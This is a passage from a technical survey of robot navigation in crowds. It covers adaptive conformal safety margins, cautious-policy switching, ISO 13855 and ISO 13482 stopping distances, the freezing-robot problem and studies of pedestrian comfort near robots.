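A policy can also learn to handle differences between people without scoring anyone. Shen and colleagues gave each simulated pedestrian a different probability of reacting to the robot and lowered the average during training, much as Pohland and colleagues gradually raised the noise. Their policy receives only people's positions relative to the robot and has to infer who is reacting from how those positions change. In the least responsive of their test crowds, it collided in 6% of runs, compared with 22% for SARL. The two policies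 also have different networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, but it is consistent with the Berkeley finding that a more varied training crowd can provide much of the benefit.

A robot can also test people's reactions. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), the robot maintains a probability estimate of each person's personality and chooses movements that will reveal more about it. Chen, Taketsugu and Ukita decided against this because it disturbs the people the robot is supposed to avoid. PRISM relies only on observation, but it needs three seconds of a person's track before it produces any estimate, which would leave the robot in the corridor one second to use the estimate.

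## Setting safety margins from recent prediction errors

The Berkeley policy converts a pedestrian's deviation score into a distance using a formula that the researchers chose by hand. A robot can also set the distance directly from its recent prediction errors. If its forecasts of a pedestrian's position have recently been off by up to half a metre, it leaves half a metre around the next forecast. Most such methods come from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses past errors to set a margin with a known chance of being wide enough.

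Standard conformal prediction needs recorded walks that the predictor was not trained on. An engineer runs the predictor on these walks, measures its errors, and uses them to set the radius of a safety circle around the next forecast. With 99 errors and a target of 10% misses, the radius is the 90th smallest error. The circle will then contain the person with at least 90% probability, however good or bad the predictor is. This holds only if the new walk comes from the same mix of behaviour as the recorded ones. If the engineer recorded people strolling and the robot meets people running for a train, the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

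### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès removed this condition by correcting the margin after every forecast, a method they called adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*). Their version adjusts which percentile of the past errors sets the radius. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, describe a simpler version that adjusts the radius itself:

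*q*<sub>t+1</sub> = *q*<sub>t</sub> + *η*(*m*<sub>t</sub> − *α*)

Here *q* is the radius, *α* is the target share of misses and *η* is a step size in metres. The value of *m* is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle (a miss) and 0 if they were inside it (a hit).

With a target miss rate of 10%, a step size of 0.1 metres and a radius of 0.40 metres, a miss adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 metres, so the radius grows to 0.49 metres. A hit subtracts 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 metres, so the radius shrinks from 0.40 to 0.39 metres.

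Nine hits shrink the radius as much as one miss enlarges it, so the radius holds steady only when one forecast in ten misses. If misses are more common, the radius grows until they become rarer. The rule assumes nothing about how people walk, except that the errors have some upper limit. Bayesian model confidence, by contrast, requires a model that gives a probability for every step.

The step size determines how quickly the radius adapts. If a person's errors jump to 1 metre and stay there, a radius that starts at 0.40 metres passes 1 metre after 14 misses with a step size of 0.05 metres, seven with 0.1 metres and four with 0.2 metres. With a large step size the radius adapts sooner, but it also changes sharply after every isolated miss.

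The original version lowers its working miss rate after each miss, and once that rate falls below zero, the radius becomes infinite. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05 (here a change in the rate, not a distance), three misses in a row are enough to cause this. The simpler version avoids this problem.

### Training a policy with the radii

Yao, Zhang and colleagues combined these radii with reinforcement learning in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. Their software forecasts each person's next five positions and gives each forecast its own radius, which starts at 0.1 metres for the first position and 0.5 metres for the fifth. They tested both a constant-velocity predictor and the Gumbel Social Transformer, a neural network that models how people affect one another.

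No single step size suits everyone, so the software runs three copies of the update rule, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 metres. Each copy produces a radius, and the software picks one of the three at random, favouring the copies that have recently done best. The technique comes from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès. The formula that Yao and colleagues print for comparing the copies looks wrong. It penalises a radius that is too large nine times as heavily as one that is too small by the same amount, and a 90% target requires the reverse. This may be a misprint. Any error would affect only the choice among the three radii, and in their check the circles contained 90% to 92% of the true positions.

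The policy receives the forecasts and radii as inputs. Training also penalizes the robot for entering the area around a person's current position or the circles around the first two forecasts, and the penalty increases with the depth of the intrusion. The Berkeley reward gave its discomfort penalty a fixed weight. Here, training raises the weight while the average penalty per run is above a chosen limit and lowers it while the average is below.

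The researchers trained the policy in a 12-by-12-metre square among 20 ORCA pedestrians who ignored the robot. They then tested it in four crowds: the same kind as in training, the two unfamiliar ones described earlier (one with some people rushing, one following the social force model), and one with people walking in tight groups. The table compares the full method, using the neural predictor, with a version that had neither the radii nor the intrusion cost.

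| Test crowd | Success, without | Success, full | Collisions, without | Collisions, full | Time, without (s) | Time, full (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 92.67% | 96.93% | 7.33% | 2.93% | 12.89 | 17.54 |
| Some people rushing | 74.19% | 87.17% | 25.81% | 12.75% | 13.31 | 18.32 |
| Social force model | 95.68% | 98.96% | 4.32% | 1.04% | 12.35 | 18.18 |
| Groups | 71.07% | 94.13% | 28.93% | 5.71% | 14.87 | 20.19 |

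The largest gain was among groups. Among rushing people, the full method halved collisions, but the robot still hit someone in one run out of eight. Constant-velocity prediction did about as well as the neural predictor, with collisions in 12.75% of runs among rushing people and 5.41% among groups. This agrees with the laboratory tests by Poddar and colleagues, in which the choice of predictor made little difference to how the robot drove.

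Without the intrusion cost, the radii made little difference in the familiar crowd. With the radii alone, the robot still collided in 23.04% of runs among rushing people and 16.88% among groups. Yao and colleagues did not test the intrusion cost with a fixed radius, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the radii adapting to each person.

Much of the gain in the familiar crowd seems to come from taking slower, longer routes. When the researchers relaxed the cost limit until the robot needed only 12.97 seconds, it collided in 6.24% of runs, not much better than the 7.33% for the version without radii. With an intermediate limit, it collided in 3.04% of runs and took 16.16 seconds. The researchers trained one network for each of these limits and tested these networks only in the familiar crowd, so the comparison doesn't show whether slower, longer routes also explain the gains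 elsewhere.

Yao and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace. Its laser scanner updated about six times a second. In one trial a person walked in circles around the robot, which the predictor failed to predict, and the radii for the later forecasts grew large. When the person stopped, the radii took about three seconds to shrink to almost nothing. In another trial the robot slowed for someone crossing its path and passed behind them. It also reached its goal through dense crowds. For the real robot, the paper reports no collision rate, number of trials or comparison with another method.

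### What the guarantee leaves out

The promise of 10% misses applies to the long run, and an encounter in a corridor is short. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that after *T* forecasts the share of misses is within

(*b* + *η*)/(*ηT*)

of the target, where *b* is the largest possible error. With errors of up to 1 metre and a step size of 0.1 metres, this is 11/*T*. To get within one percentage point of the target takes 1,100 forecasts, or more than seven minutes of watching the same person at one forecast every 0.4 seconds. The robot in the corridor has time for ten forecasts before it meets the woman. The bound is then 110 percentage points, which rules nothing out. A robot that keeps a separate radius for each person also starts counting again with every new person.

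Measurements show how far the share can drift in the meantime. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested the circles of Yao and colleagues among people who crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. The target was 90%. Ten steps into a run, the circles for the next step contained 88% of people. After 40 steps they contained 52%, and after 80 steps 91%. (The software capped the radii at 1 metre, which by itself voids the formal guarantee.)

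The radius also can't be used to anticipate a person's first surprising movement, because it depends only on past errors. If a man walks steadily for ten forecasts, his radius shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30 metres. If he then turns round, a constant-velocity forecast is wrong by 0.96 metres one step later, over three times the radius. The rule then raises the radius to only 0.39 metres, because it adds the same 9 centimetres however far outside the circle the person was. The steadiest walkers therefore have the smallest margins when they do something unexpected. No choice of step size fixes this. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a guarantee at every moment, without assumptions about the data, would require infinitely large margins.

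A good radius does not guarantee good driving either. Yao and colleagues trained two policies with the same kind of radii, one among pedestrians who avoided the robot and the other among pedestrians who ignored it. The first policy collided in 0.93% of runs with pedestrians who avoided the robot and in 49.52% with pedestrians who ignored it. The second collided in 0.08% of runs with pedestrians who avoided the robot and in 2.93% with pedestrians who ignored it.

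### When people react to the robot

Safety margins change how the robot moves, and people respond to its movement. Suppose an engineer calibrates the radii while the robot drives straight through a hall. When the planner uses those radii, the robot takes a wider path, people walk differently around it, and the recorded errors no longer describe them. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. The adaptive rule's long-run guarantee still holds because it applies to any sequence of errors, but ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee.

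In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, using a forecast that ignored this reaction. Safety circles calibrated only once contained the pedestrian's whole path in almost none of the runs, against a target of 90%. The guarantee had failed, although many of the misses would have been harmless because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

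Their own method kept to the 90% target. Before each change of plan, it enlarges the measured radius by the largest shift the change could cause in the pedestrian's path, so the engineer has to know a limit on how strongly people react. The simulation also repeated each plan 1,000 times before revising it, which is hardly practical with real pedestrians.

Binny and Dixit recalibrate the radius repeatedly until it stops changing. They prove that this works if people's reactions to each change are mild enough. For instance, if widening the radius by 10 centimetres changes people's movements so that another 5 are needed, then another 2.5, with each further increase being half the last, the total increase settles at 20 centimetres. If the first 10 centimetres created a need for another 12, the radius might never settle. In simulations with two or three agents, their method improved success rates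 by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, recalibrate the radii inside the robot's planner while it drives. The software first plans a path as if its forecasts were exact. It then simulates people reacting to that path, measures how wrong the forecasts would be, sets the radii from those errors and plans again. In the main version it repeats this three times before the robot moves. If the simulated people behave like the real ones, the robot has suitable radii before it mispredicts the people in front of it.

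In 100 simulated runs among ten people, a person's next five positions all fell within the radii 93% of the time. The figure was 85% for radii calibrated in advance on people without a robot, and 89% to 91% for two adaptive versions. All were above the 75% that the settings were meant to ensure. With every method, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 98% or 99% of runs, so the better coverage did not make it more successful. When the robot replanned at every step instead of every five, one of the adaptive versions had the best coverage, 96% against 90%, but the robot took 12.95 seconds to reach the goal instead of 11.33.

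Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the robot's whole planned path. If the repeated planning settles down and a path exists, the probability of avoiding everyone is at least

1 − *αNT*

for *N* people and *T* forecast steps. In their experiment *α* was 0.05, with ten people and five steps, so the lower limit is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. A probability can't be negative, so at these settings the theorem promises nothing. A 90% guarantee would need an *α* of 0.002, and therefore much larger circles. The simulated people in the planner and in the tests also both followed ORCA, which the researchers suspect is why one round of recalibration worked about as well as ten. They have not yet tried the method with real people.

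### When no path satisfies the margins

Large circles can cover all the free space and leave the planner with no permissible path, which is one reason robots freeze. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by separating planning from checking. Its planner treats the circles as penalties instead of barriers, so it can still propose a path when they overlap. A second program then checks whether the path stays clear of every circle for the next 12 steps. If it doesn't, the program tries a set of prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, the robot brakes and the software records that it had no certified action.

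The guarantee caps the share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone. The cap is the sum of the target rate, a term that shrinks over time, and the recorded share of steps at which the software lost track of a person or had no certified action. Including those recorded steps is more candid than assuming that a safe fallback always exists, but it may leave a robot in a dense crowd with a very weak guarantee. The second term also shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/log *T* after *T* steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it.

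Guo and colleagues simulated crowds of 4, 8 and 12 people who walked towards the robot, across its path or in all directions, and ran each combination ten times. CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs in every setting and collided in at most 10%. An older planner that used adaptive conformal prediction was far too cautious. With eight people walking towards it, its runs lasted 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and it never reached the goal within the time limit. Its radii had repeatedly become infinite because of the weakness in the original update rule.

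With only ten runs, a single collision changes the collision rate by ten percentage points. CoCoNav collided in 10% of runs in the main comparison, but in 20% in a separate test of its components in the same setting. Removing the checking program reduced the average closest distance to people from 0.56 to 0.52 metres and saved about two seconds, so the program's measured benefit was small. The team also ran the system on a four-legged robot but gives no results. The method doesn't account for errors in detecting where people are.

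### Ellipses instead of circles

A circular margin wastes space when most errors lie along one line. If a person's route is easy to predict but their speed is not, the forecasts will usually be ahead of or behind them, and seldom to one side. Li and colleagues therefore use an ellipse for each person. The directions of earlier errors determine its shape, and the update rule sets its size.

The ellipses covered 0.35 square metres on average, compared with 0.89 for the circles, but contained people more often. In the crossing crowd, for predictions one step ahead, the ellipses contained 81% of people and the circles 77%, both below the 90% target.

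Li and colleagues also changed the training so that the cost limit applies to the average of the worst 5% of runs instead of the average of all runs. They tested the new training with circles as well, to separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows the share of runs with a collision in three unfamiliar crowds.

| Test crowd | Yao and colleagues | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
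|---|---|---|---|
| People crossing the route | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% |
| People merging into the route | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% |
| People speeding up during the run | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% |

The ellipses helped most with crossing crowds, where errors have a clear direction. When people sped up, the best version still hit someone in about a quarter of runs. Nearly all of the improvement in those runs came from the new training, and the difference between circles and ellipses was smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

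Smaller margins also let the robot pass closer to people. In the familiar crowd, it spent 4.29% of its time in places that someone was about to occupy, compared with 3.07% under the method of Yao and colleagues. In the merging crowd, the figures were 6.14% and 4.33%, respectively. Li and colleagues demonstrated the policy on a physical robot, but they report no measurements of its distance from people or how those people felt about it.

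## Keeping away, slowing down or stopping

When a robot has low confidence in its prediction of what a person will do, it can give that person more room, slow down, switch to a cautious policy for everyone nearby, or stop. Designers can also make the robot plan from the start as if anyone might do anything. Giving people more room helps only if there is space to do so. In a corridor the robot can move aside by perhaps a metre, and after that it can only change its speed.

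### More room or less speed

When there is plenty of space, a robot can give one person more room with little delay. It keeps its speed, takes a slightly longer path and passes everyone else as before. The adaptive discomfort distance of Pohland and colleagues works this way. In a crowd, though, moving away from one person often means moving towards another.

Some policies draw a danger zone around each person, sized by the person's speed and apparent age. Speed is a sensible basis because a fast walker covers more ground before the robot can react. In half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 80 centimetres, while one walking at 0.5 metres per second moves 25. But a zone based on speed is smallest around someone standing still, who may set off at any moment. Age is a weaker basis because the robot has to estimate it from a camera image, and a zone based on age doesn't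 grow when an adult starts to behave oddly.

Slowing down needs no extra width, but it doesn't settle which way the person and the robot will each go. The woman in the corridor would meet the robot after 4 seconds. If the robot halves its speed to 0.15 metres per second, they meet after 4.4 seconds, because she walks much faster than the robot drives. The main benefit of driving slowly is that the robot can stop sooner.

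### Switching to a cautious policy

Katyal, Hager and Huang (2020), in *Intent-Aware Pedestrian Prediction for Adaptive Crowd Navigation*, gave a simulated robot two policies. The fast one had a preferred speed of 2 metres per second, and the cautious one was limited to 1. A neural network predicted where each pedestrian would walk. When the network's final displacement error was more than three standard deviations above its average in training, the robot switched to the cautious policy.

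The researchers trained the fast policy, a version of SARL, among ORCA pedestrians who all had the same settings. They then varied the pedestrians' preferred speed, their size, and how far away and how far ahead they looked for collisions. With five pedestrians, the fast policy collided in 5 of 500 runs before the change and in 70 afterwards. The table shows how much switching helped among the unfamiliar pedestrians. Its times cover only runs without a collision.

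| Pedestrians | Runs with a collision, fast policy only | Same, with switching | Time, fast policy only (s) | Time, with switching (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 40 | 4.62 | 6.74 |
| 10 | 99 | 54 | 5.21 | 8.49 |
| 15 | 205 | 132 | 5.30 | 8.69 |
| 20 | 324 | 237 | 5.27 | 8.65 |

Switching to the cautious policy cut collisions by 43% with five pedestrians and by 27% with 20, but with 20 the robot still hit someone in almost half of the runs. With ten or more pedestrians, successful trips took over 60% longer. Driving at half speed all the way would take about 100% longer, so the robot probably used the cautious policy for more than half the distance.

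Katyal and colleagues didn't test a robot that always used the cautious policy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from detecting unfamiliar behaviour and how much from driving slowly. They compared three detectors on a robot moving among five pedestrians. Collisions fell from 68 with the weakest detector to 45 with the second and 40 with their own. Trips lengthened from 5.34 to 6.31 and 6.74 seconds, so the better detectors may have reduced collisions just by making the robot drive slowly more often.

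A switch that affects the whole policy makes sense when the whole crowd has changed, as it had in these tests. It is less suitable when one person among many behaves oddly, because the robot then slows down for everyone. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of people. If each of 20 people has an independent 5% chance of triggering the switch by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

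### The distance a robot needs to stop

Engineers who design safeguards for machinery calculate how far away a person must be for a machine to stop in time. The rules are in ISO's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024), usually called ISO 13855, from the International Organization for Standardization. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives this formula for a moving machine when the person's direction of approach is unknown:

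*S* = *KT* + *S*<sub>M</sub> + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*K* is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking, and *T* is the time the machine takes to detect the person and stop. *S*<sub>M</sub> is how far the machine travels in that time. The last two terms add distance for body parts that get past a sensor before it triggers and for uncertainties such as measurement error.

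Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If its speed is *v* metres per second and the last two terms are zero, the separation in metres is

*S* = 1.6(0.3 + *v*) + 0.3*v* + *v*²/2

| Robot's speed (m/s) | Person walks (m) | Robot travels (m) | Separation needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 1.0 | 2.08 | 0.80 | 2.88 |
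| 2.0 | 3.68 | 2.60 | 6.28 |

At 1 metre per second the robot needs about 2.9 metres, and at half that speed about 1.6. The person's walking accounts for most of this distance. Braking twice as hard would still reduce the 2.9 metres to 1.8, because the robot would stop in a shorter distance and the person would have less time to approach.

These distances are hard to keep indoors. If a robot and a person, each 0.6 metres wide, keep to opposite walls of a corridor 3.2 metres wide, the gap between them is 2 metres. The robot can't pass at 1 metre per second without breaking the rule, but it can at 0.5 metres per second. If the person walks down the middle, the gap is at most 0.7 metres, and the robot would have to slow to about 0.11 metres per second.

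The formula is conservative for someone walking past, since it assumes that they will turn straight towards the robot and keep coming. It also only ensures that the robot is stationary when the person reaches it, so the person can still walk into the robot.

### What the safety standards cover

The calculation for mobile machines is new in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855. The standard doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over. Both limits matter in public places. In tests by Yao and colleagues, rushing pedestrians moved at up to 2 metres per second, which would raise the separation for a robot travelling at 1 metre per second from 2.9 to 3.4 metres.

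It is less clear whether a robot may keep a smaller distance because it predicts that someone will step aside. ISO provides separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach, so information about where a person is heading can be taken into account. But in speed and separation control, the safety function in which a machine slows down or changes course to keep its distance, ISO's definition refers to the person's detected position and doesn't mention predicted positions. A manufacturer might be able to justify a smaller distance by measuring that someone is walking away, but would find it harder to argue that a neural network's forecast makes a direction "known".

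ISO 13482 is the safety standard for service robots, and its requirements take precedence over those of general standards such as ISO 13855 where they differ. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of its replacement, covers personal and professional service robots that travel at up to 20 kilometres per hour. Other standards cover commercial cleaning robots and driverless industrial trucks, and the draft has no requirements for robots in road traffic. It refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 but includes an instruction for designers to consider whether the figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children".

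ISO lists the new edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a testing company's advertisement for a webinar, already calls it EN ISO 13482:2026, so publication is probably close, if it hasn't already happened. For industrial mobile robots in the United States, Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the third and last part of the national standard, R15.08, appeared in September. This part covers the duties of companies that use the robots.

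In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the update to the service-robot standard covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. The criticism seems too broad if it applies to the whole standard, because the 2024 draft includes an example method for evaluating braking distance. But that example is only guidance, and a short braking distance doesn't show that a robot works well with people.

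The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. According to Humanoid Intel, an industry website, the regulation requires a new conformity assessment for robots whose safety functions use AI. This may encourage manufacturers to use learned predictions for choosing a route and leave emergency stops to conventional sensors and software.

### Treating everyone as unpredictable

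The formula in ISO 13855 applies equally to predictable and unpredictable people, and there is a good case for designing the whole robot that way. Neither a detector nor a margin based on recent errors gives warning of a steady walker's first sudden turn. A fixed rule is also easier to check, because an inspector needs to know only the robot's reaction time, its braking performance and the fastest approach speed it must allow for.

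In its strictest form, this means planning for every movement a person could physically make. The software computes a forward reachable set, which contains all the places the person could be at each future moment. For someone who can walk in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, the set after *t* seconds is a disc with a radius of 1.6*t* metres. A person in the middle of the 3.2-metre corridor could reach either wall within one second, so the software must reject any plan to pass them that takes longer than that.

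In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) call such predictions overly conservative. This fits the driving simulations by Tian and colleagues, in which worst-case planning caused frequent interventions. Fisac and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off as one between safety and "liveness", the robot's ability to get anything done. They leave it to designers or operators to decide what probability of a collision is acceptable.

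A robot can combine the two approaches by using predictions to choose its route while a separate program brakes whenever anyone comes within stopping distance, however predictable they seem. A wrong prediction then usually leads to a stop instead of a collision. Whether this is practical depends mostly on speed. At 0.3 metres per second the robot needs to keep 1.1 metres clear, which is feasible in a station hall. At 1 metre per second it needs 2.9 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy building.

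### Ruling out only the unlikely movements

Bansal and colleagues propose a compromise. Their model gives a probability to each direction *u* in which a person might walk. The software discards directions whose probability is below a threshold *δ* and treats the rest as equally possible:

allowed directions = {*u* : *P*(*u*) ≥ *δ*}

The software then works out every place the person could reach by moving only in allowed directions. After each imagined step, it updates the robot's estimate of where the person is heading, and the allowed directions change with it.

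In their main example, the model includes two possible goals, but the person walks to a point midway between them. An ordinary Bayesian prediction relied too heavily on the two goals and gave too little probability to the space straight ahead, so the simulated robot collided with the person. With the threshold, the prediction still allowed for the person walking straight ahead, and the robot kept clear. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a TurtleBot with a real person, but they don't report how many trials they ran.

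The method still protects people when the model's probabilities are somewhat wrong, as long as every movement they are likely to make passes the threshold. It does not protect someone who makes a movement the software has discarded. In the example, a person's direction varies around that of the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If there is only one goal and the threshold is a probability density of 0.2 per radian, the allowed directions lie within about 61 degrees of the goal. Someone who turned round, as about one person in 450 did on the Eindhoven landing, would leave the predicted area.

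The method frees more room the more closely people keep to their course. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second and 61 degrees off course moves 1.4 metres sideways in a second. Someone who may walk in any direction could move 1.6 metres, so ruling out angles above 61 degrees hardly helps the robot get past in a corridor. If the model can safely limit people to 15 degrees, the sideways movement falls to 0.4 metres, which leaves the robot much more space.

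Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot has to watch someone before it can stop guarding against random movement. In their second example, the person either walks nearly straight or moves in random directions, and the robot starts with a 90% probability that the movement is random. If the person walks nearly straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to raise the probability of that to 90%, depending on how much the person veers. The woman in the corridor would reach the robot in 4 seconds, so a robot that starts with this estimate may have to guard against random movement for the whole encounter.

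### The freezing robot problem

Large margins can leave a robot with nowhere to go, which is the freezing robot problem that Trautman and Krause described in 2010. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), which presents a navigation method for dense crowds, notes that the robot may stay where it is indefinitely if the people in front don't make way.

One cause is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. Suppose a man is walking towards the robot down the middle of the 3.2-metre corridor, with room for the robot and 0.7 metres to spare on either side of him. If the margin around his predicted position grows by 0.25 metres for every second of the forecast, it fills the spare room after 2.8 seconds, and the robot finds no way past him if they would meet later than that. With only one man, the problem goes away as he gets closer, because the forecast of the moment they pass becomes more certain.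 In a steady stream of people the problem persists, because somebody is always three seconds away.

Better forecasts can reduce this kind of freezing. In crowds of about one or two people per square metre, *DenseCAvoid* added pedestrian predictions to a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The robot froze up to 48% less often than without predictions, and its trips took about as long.

But a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. Suppose three people are walking abreast towards a robot 60 centimetres wide, evenly spaced across the corridor. They take up 1.8 metres in total and leave four gaps of 35 centimetres, so even a perfect forecast of their present paths would show no way through. If they moved closer together and against one wall, as people often do for one another, the gaps would combine into a single space of 1.4 metres and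 the robot would fit easily.

According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, Trautman and his colleagues' remedy is for the robot to expect people to cooperate. With joint prediction, the robot's plan to drive forward assumes that the three people will make room. Cooperation like this explains how anyone gets through a crowd, but relying on it means that the robot drives towards a gap that doesn't exist yet.

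Instead of the three people, the robot could meet one man who is looking at his phone and walking straight at it at 1.2 metres per second. To pass with 30 centimetres between them, their centres have to be 0.9 metres apart sideways. A joint prediction that splits this distance equally has each of them move 0.45 metres aside. If the man doesn't move aside, their paths still overlap by 15 centimetres, and they collide.

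The robot can recover if it stops relying on his cooperation early enough. At 0.3 metres per second, moving the other 0.45 metres takes 1.5 seconds, during which he walks 1.8 metres. So the robot has to start this move while he is at least 1.8 metres away, and sooner if its wheels can't move it directly sideways.

The robot car that assumed drivers would always react and the policy that Yao and colleagues trained among cooperative pedestrians both often collided when others didn't react. Joint prediction is still the better way to plan a route through a crowd, but the robot also needs to estimate whether each person is giving way and keep enough distance to stop if they aren't.

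### When stopping makes things worse

Stopping keeps a robot from driving into anyone, but it can leave the robot in someone's way. Suppose a robot is crossing a walkway at 0.5 metres per second and has another 0.6 metres to go before it clears the path of a person three metres away, who is approaching at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot carries on, it clears the path in 1.2 seconds, before the person arrives at 1.9 seconds. If it brakes, it stops after 28 centimetres with part of its body still in the path. The person then has to notice it and step aside, which someone looking at a phone may not do.

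When a robot stops, it leaves other people to avoid a collision, and some of them can't easily do so. Passengers leaving a plane had to avoid the stuck airport robot, and a delivery robot in West Hollywood stopped in front of a man on a mobility scooter. A wheelchair user who meets a stationary robot on a narrow pavement may have no way round except the road. An emergency stop can also surprise anyone walking close behind.

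The danger is greater during an evacuation, when a robot that waits for the crowd to clear could obstruct an exit for as long as people keep coming. The draft of ISO 13482 has a section on moving robots in emergencies.

Even stopping is difficult for some robots. A robot on two wheels or two legs has to keep balancing, so it may fall on someone if a safety system cuts its power. ISO has a working group on the safety of industrial mobile robots of this kind. A four-wheeled robot can have a milder version of the problem, because hard braking may tip it over or throw off its load. This limits how much stronger brakes can shorten its stopping distance.

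A robot therefore needs fallbacks other than stopping where it is. On the walkway, it should finish crossing if the way ahead is clear. In a corridor, it can pull over to the wall while it brakes, leaving people room to pass. Both manoeuvres require predicting where people will go, so even when the robot's confidence in its forecasts has dropped, it may still have to use them to choose a safe place to stop.

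## What makes people feel comfortable and safe near a moving robot

People's comfort near a robot may not reflect whether it can always stop in time. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, sent a robot towards volunteers at 2.8 metres per second in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the stopping-distance table, a robot at that speed would need 9.7 metres to guarantee that it stopped before reaching somebody. The volunteers still rated their comfort at 3.56 out of 5 on average. Researchers therefore can't use the physical risk to calculate how safe people feel, and have to ask people or observe them.

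### Ratings, questionnaires, body signals and avoidance

Most studies ask people to rate each encounter on a five- or seven-point scale. The answers depend on the wording. Jafari and colleagues used a scale from 1 for the most dangerous encounter to 5 for the most comfortable, which leaves no obvious answer for someone who felt safe but found the robot annoying. Ratings also depend on earlier encounters. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), a robot passed people at the same set of distances in two orders. The average rating was 6.19 out of 7 when each pass was further away than the last, and 5.64 when each was closer.

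Standard questionnaires combine several questions, so the wording of any one matters less. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used two parts of the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, one for sociability (warm, trustworthy, likeable, friendly) and one for disturbance (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird). Neither part directly measures whether a person felt safe. The study also used the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which measures people's existing opinions of robots. Answers to its questions about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the variation between participants in sociability ratings, but less than 1% in disturbance ratings. A low sociability rating may therefore reflect a participant's existing attitudes as much as the robot itself.

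Researchers can record heart rate and skin conductance throughout an encounter, and neither depends on how a question is worded. But both also rise with exertion and excitement, so they are hard to interpret in someone who is walking. Kivrak and colleagues used physiological data to evaluate a navigation system in 2020. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found a robot that used the social force model more comfortable and less threatening than one without social behaviour, although that comparison was qualitative.

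In a second experiment, Neggers and colleagues measured how far 21 people moved out of a robot's way. They moved about 12 centimetres further from the robot when it was on course to pass within 60 centimetres of them, and about 8 centimetres when it was on course to pass at 80 centimetres. But the size of this detour didn't predict their comfort ratings. Someone may step aside out of politeness, or feel comfortable because there was room to step aside.

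### Hall's distance zones

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone extends to 45 centimetres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to about 3.6 metres, and the public zone lies beyond that. Hall described how people behave with one another, and he expected the distances to vary between cultures. Many robotics researchers nevertheless use his zones to decide how close a robot may come.

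Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006) asked ten people to rate a robot that passed them in a corridor. People were less comfortable when the robot entered their intimate zone, but they also thought it didn't need to steer very wide of them.

Neggers and colleagues measured the effect of distance more finely. In their first experiment, 32 people aged 19 to 81 walked along a corridor while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove past at 0.35 metres per second. The closest distance between the centres of the person and the robot ranged from 50 to 130 centimetres. Average comfort rose from 4.12 out of 7 at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110. Beyond 90 centimetres, an extra 10 centimetres made no significant difference.

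The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the ratings:

*C* = 1 + *a*(1 − exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²))

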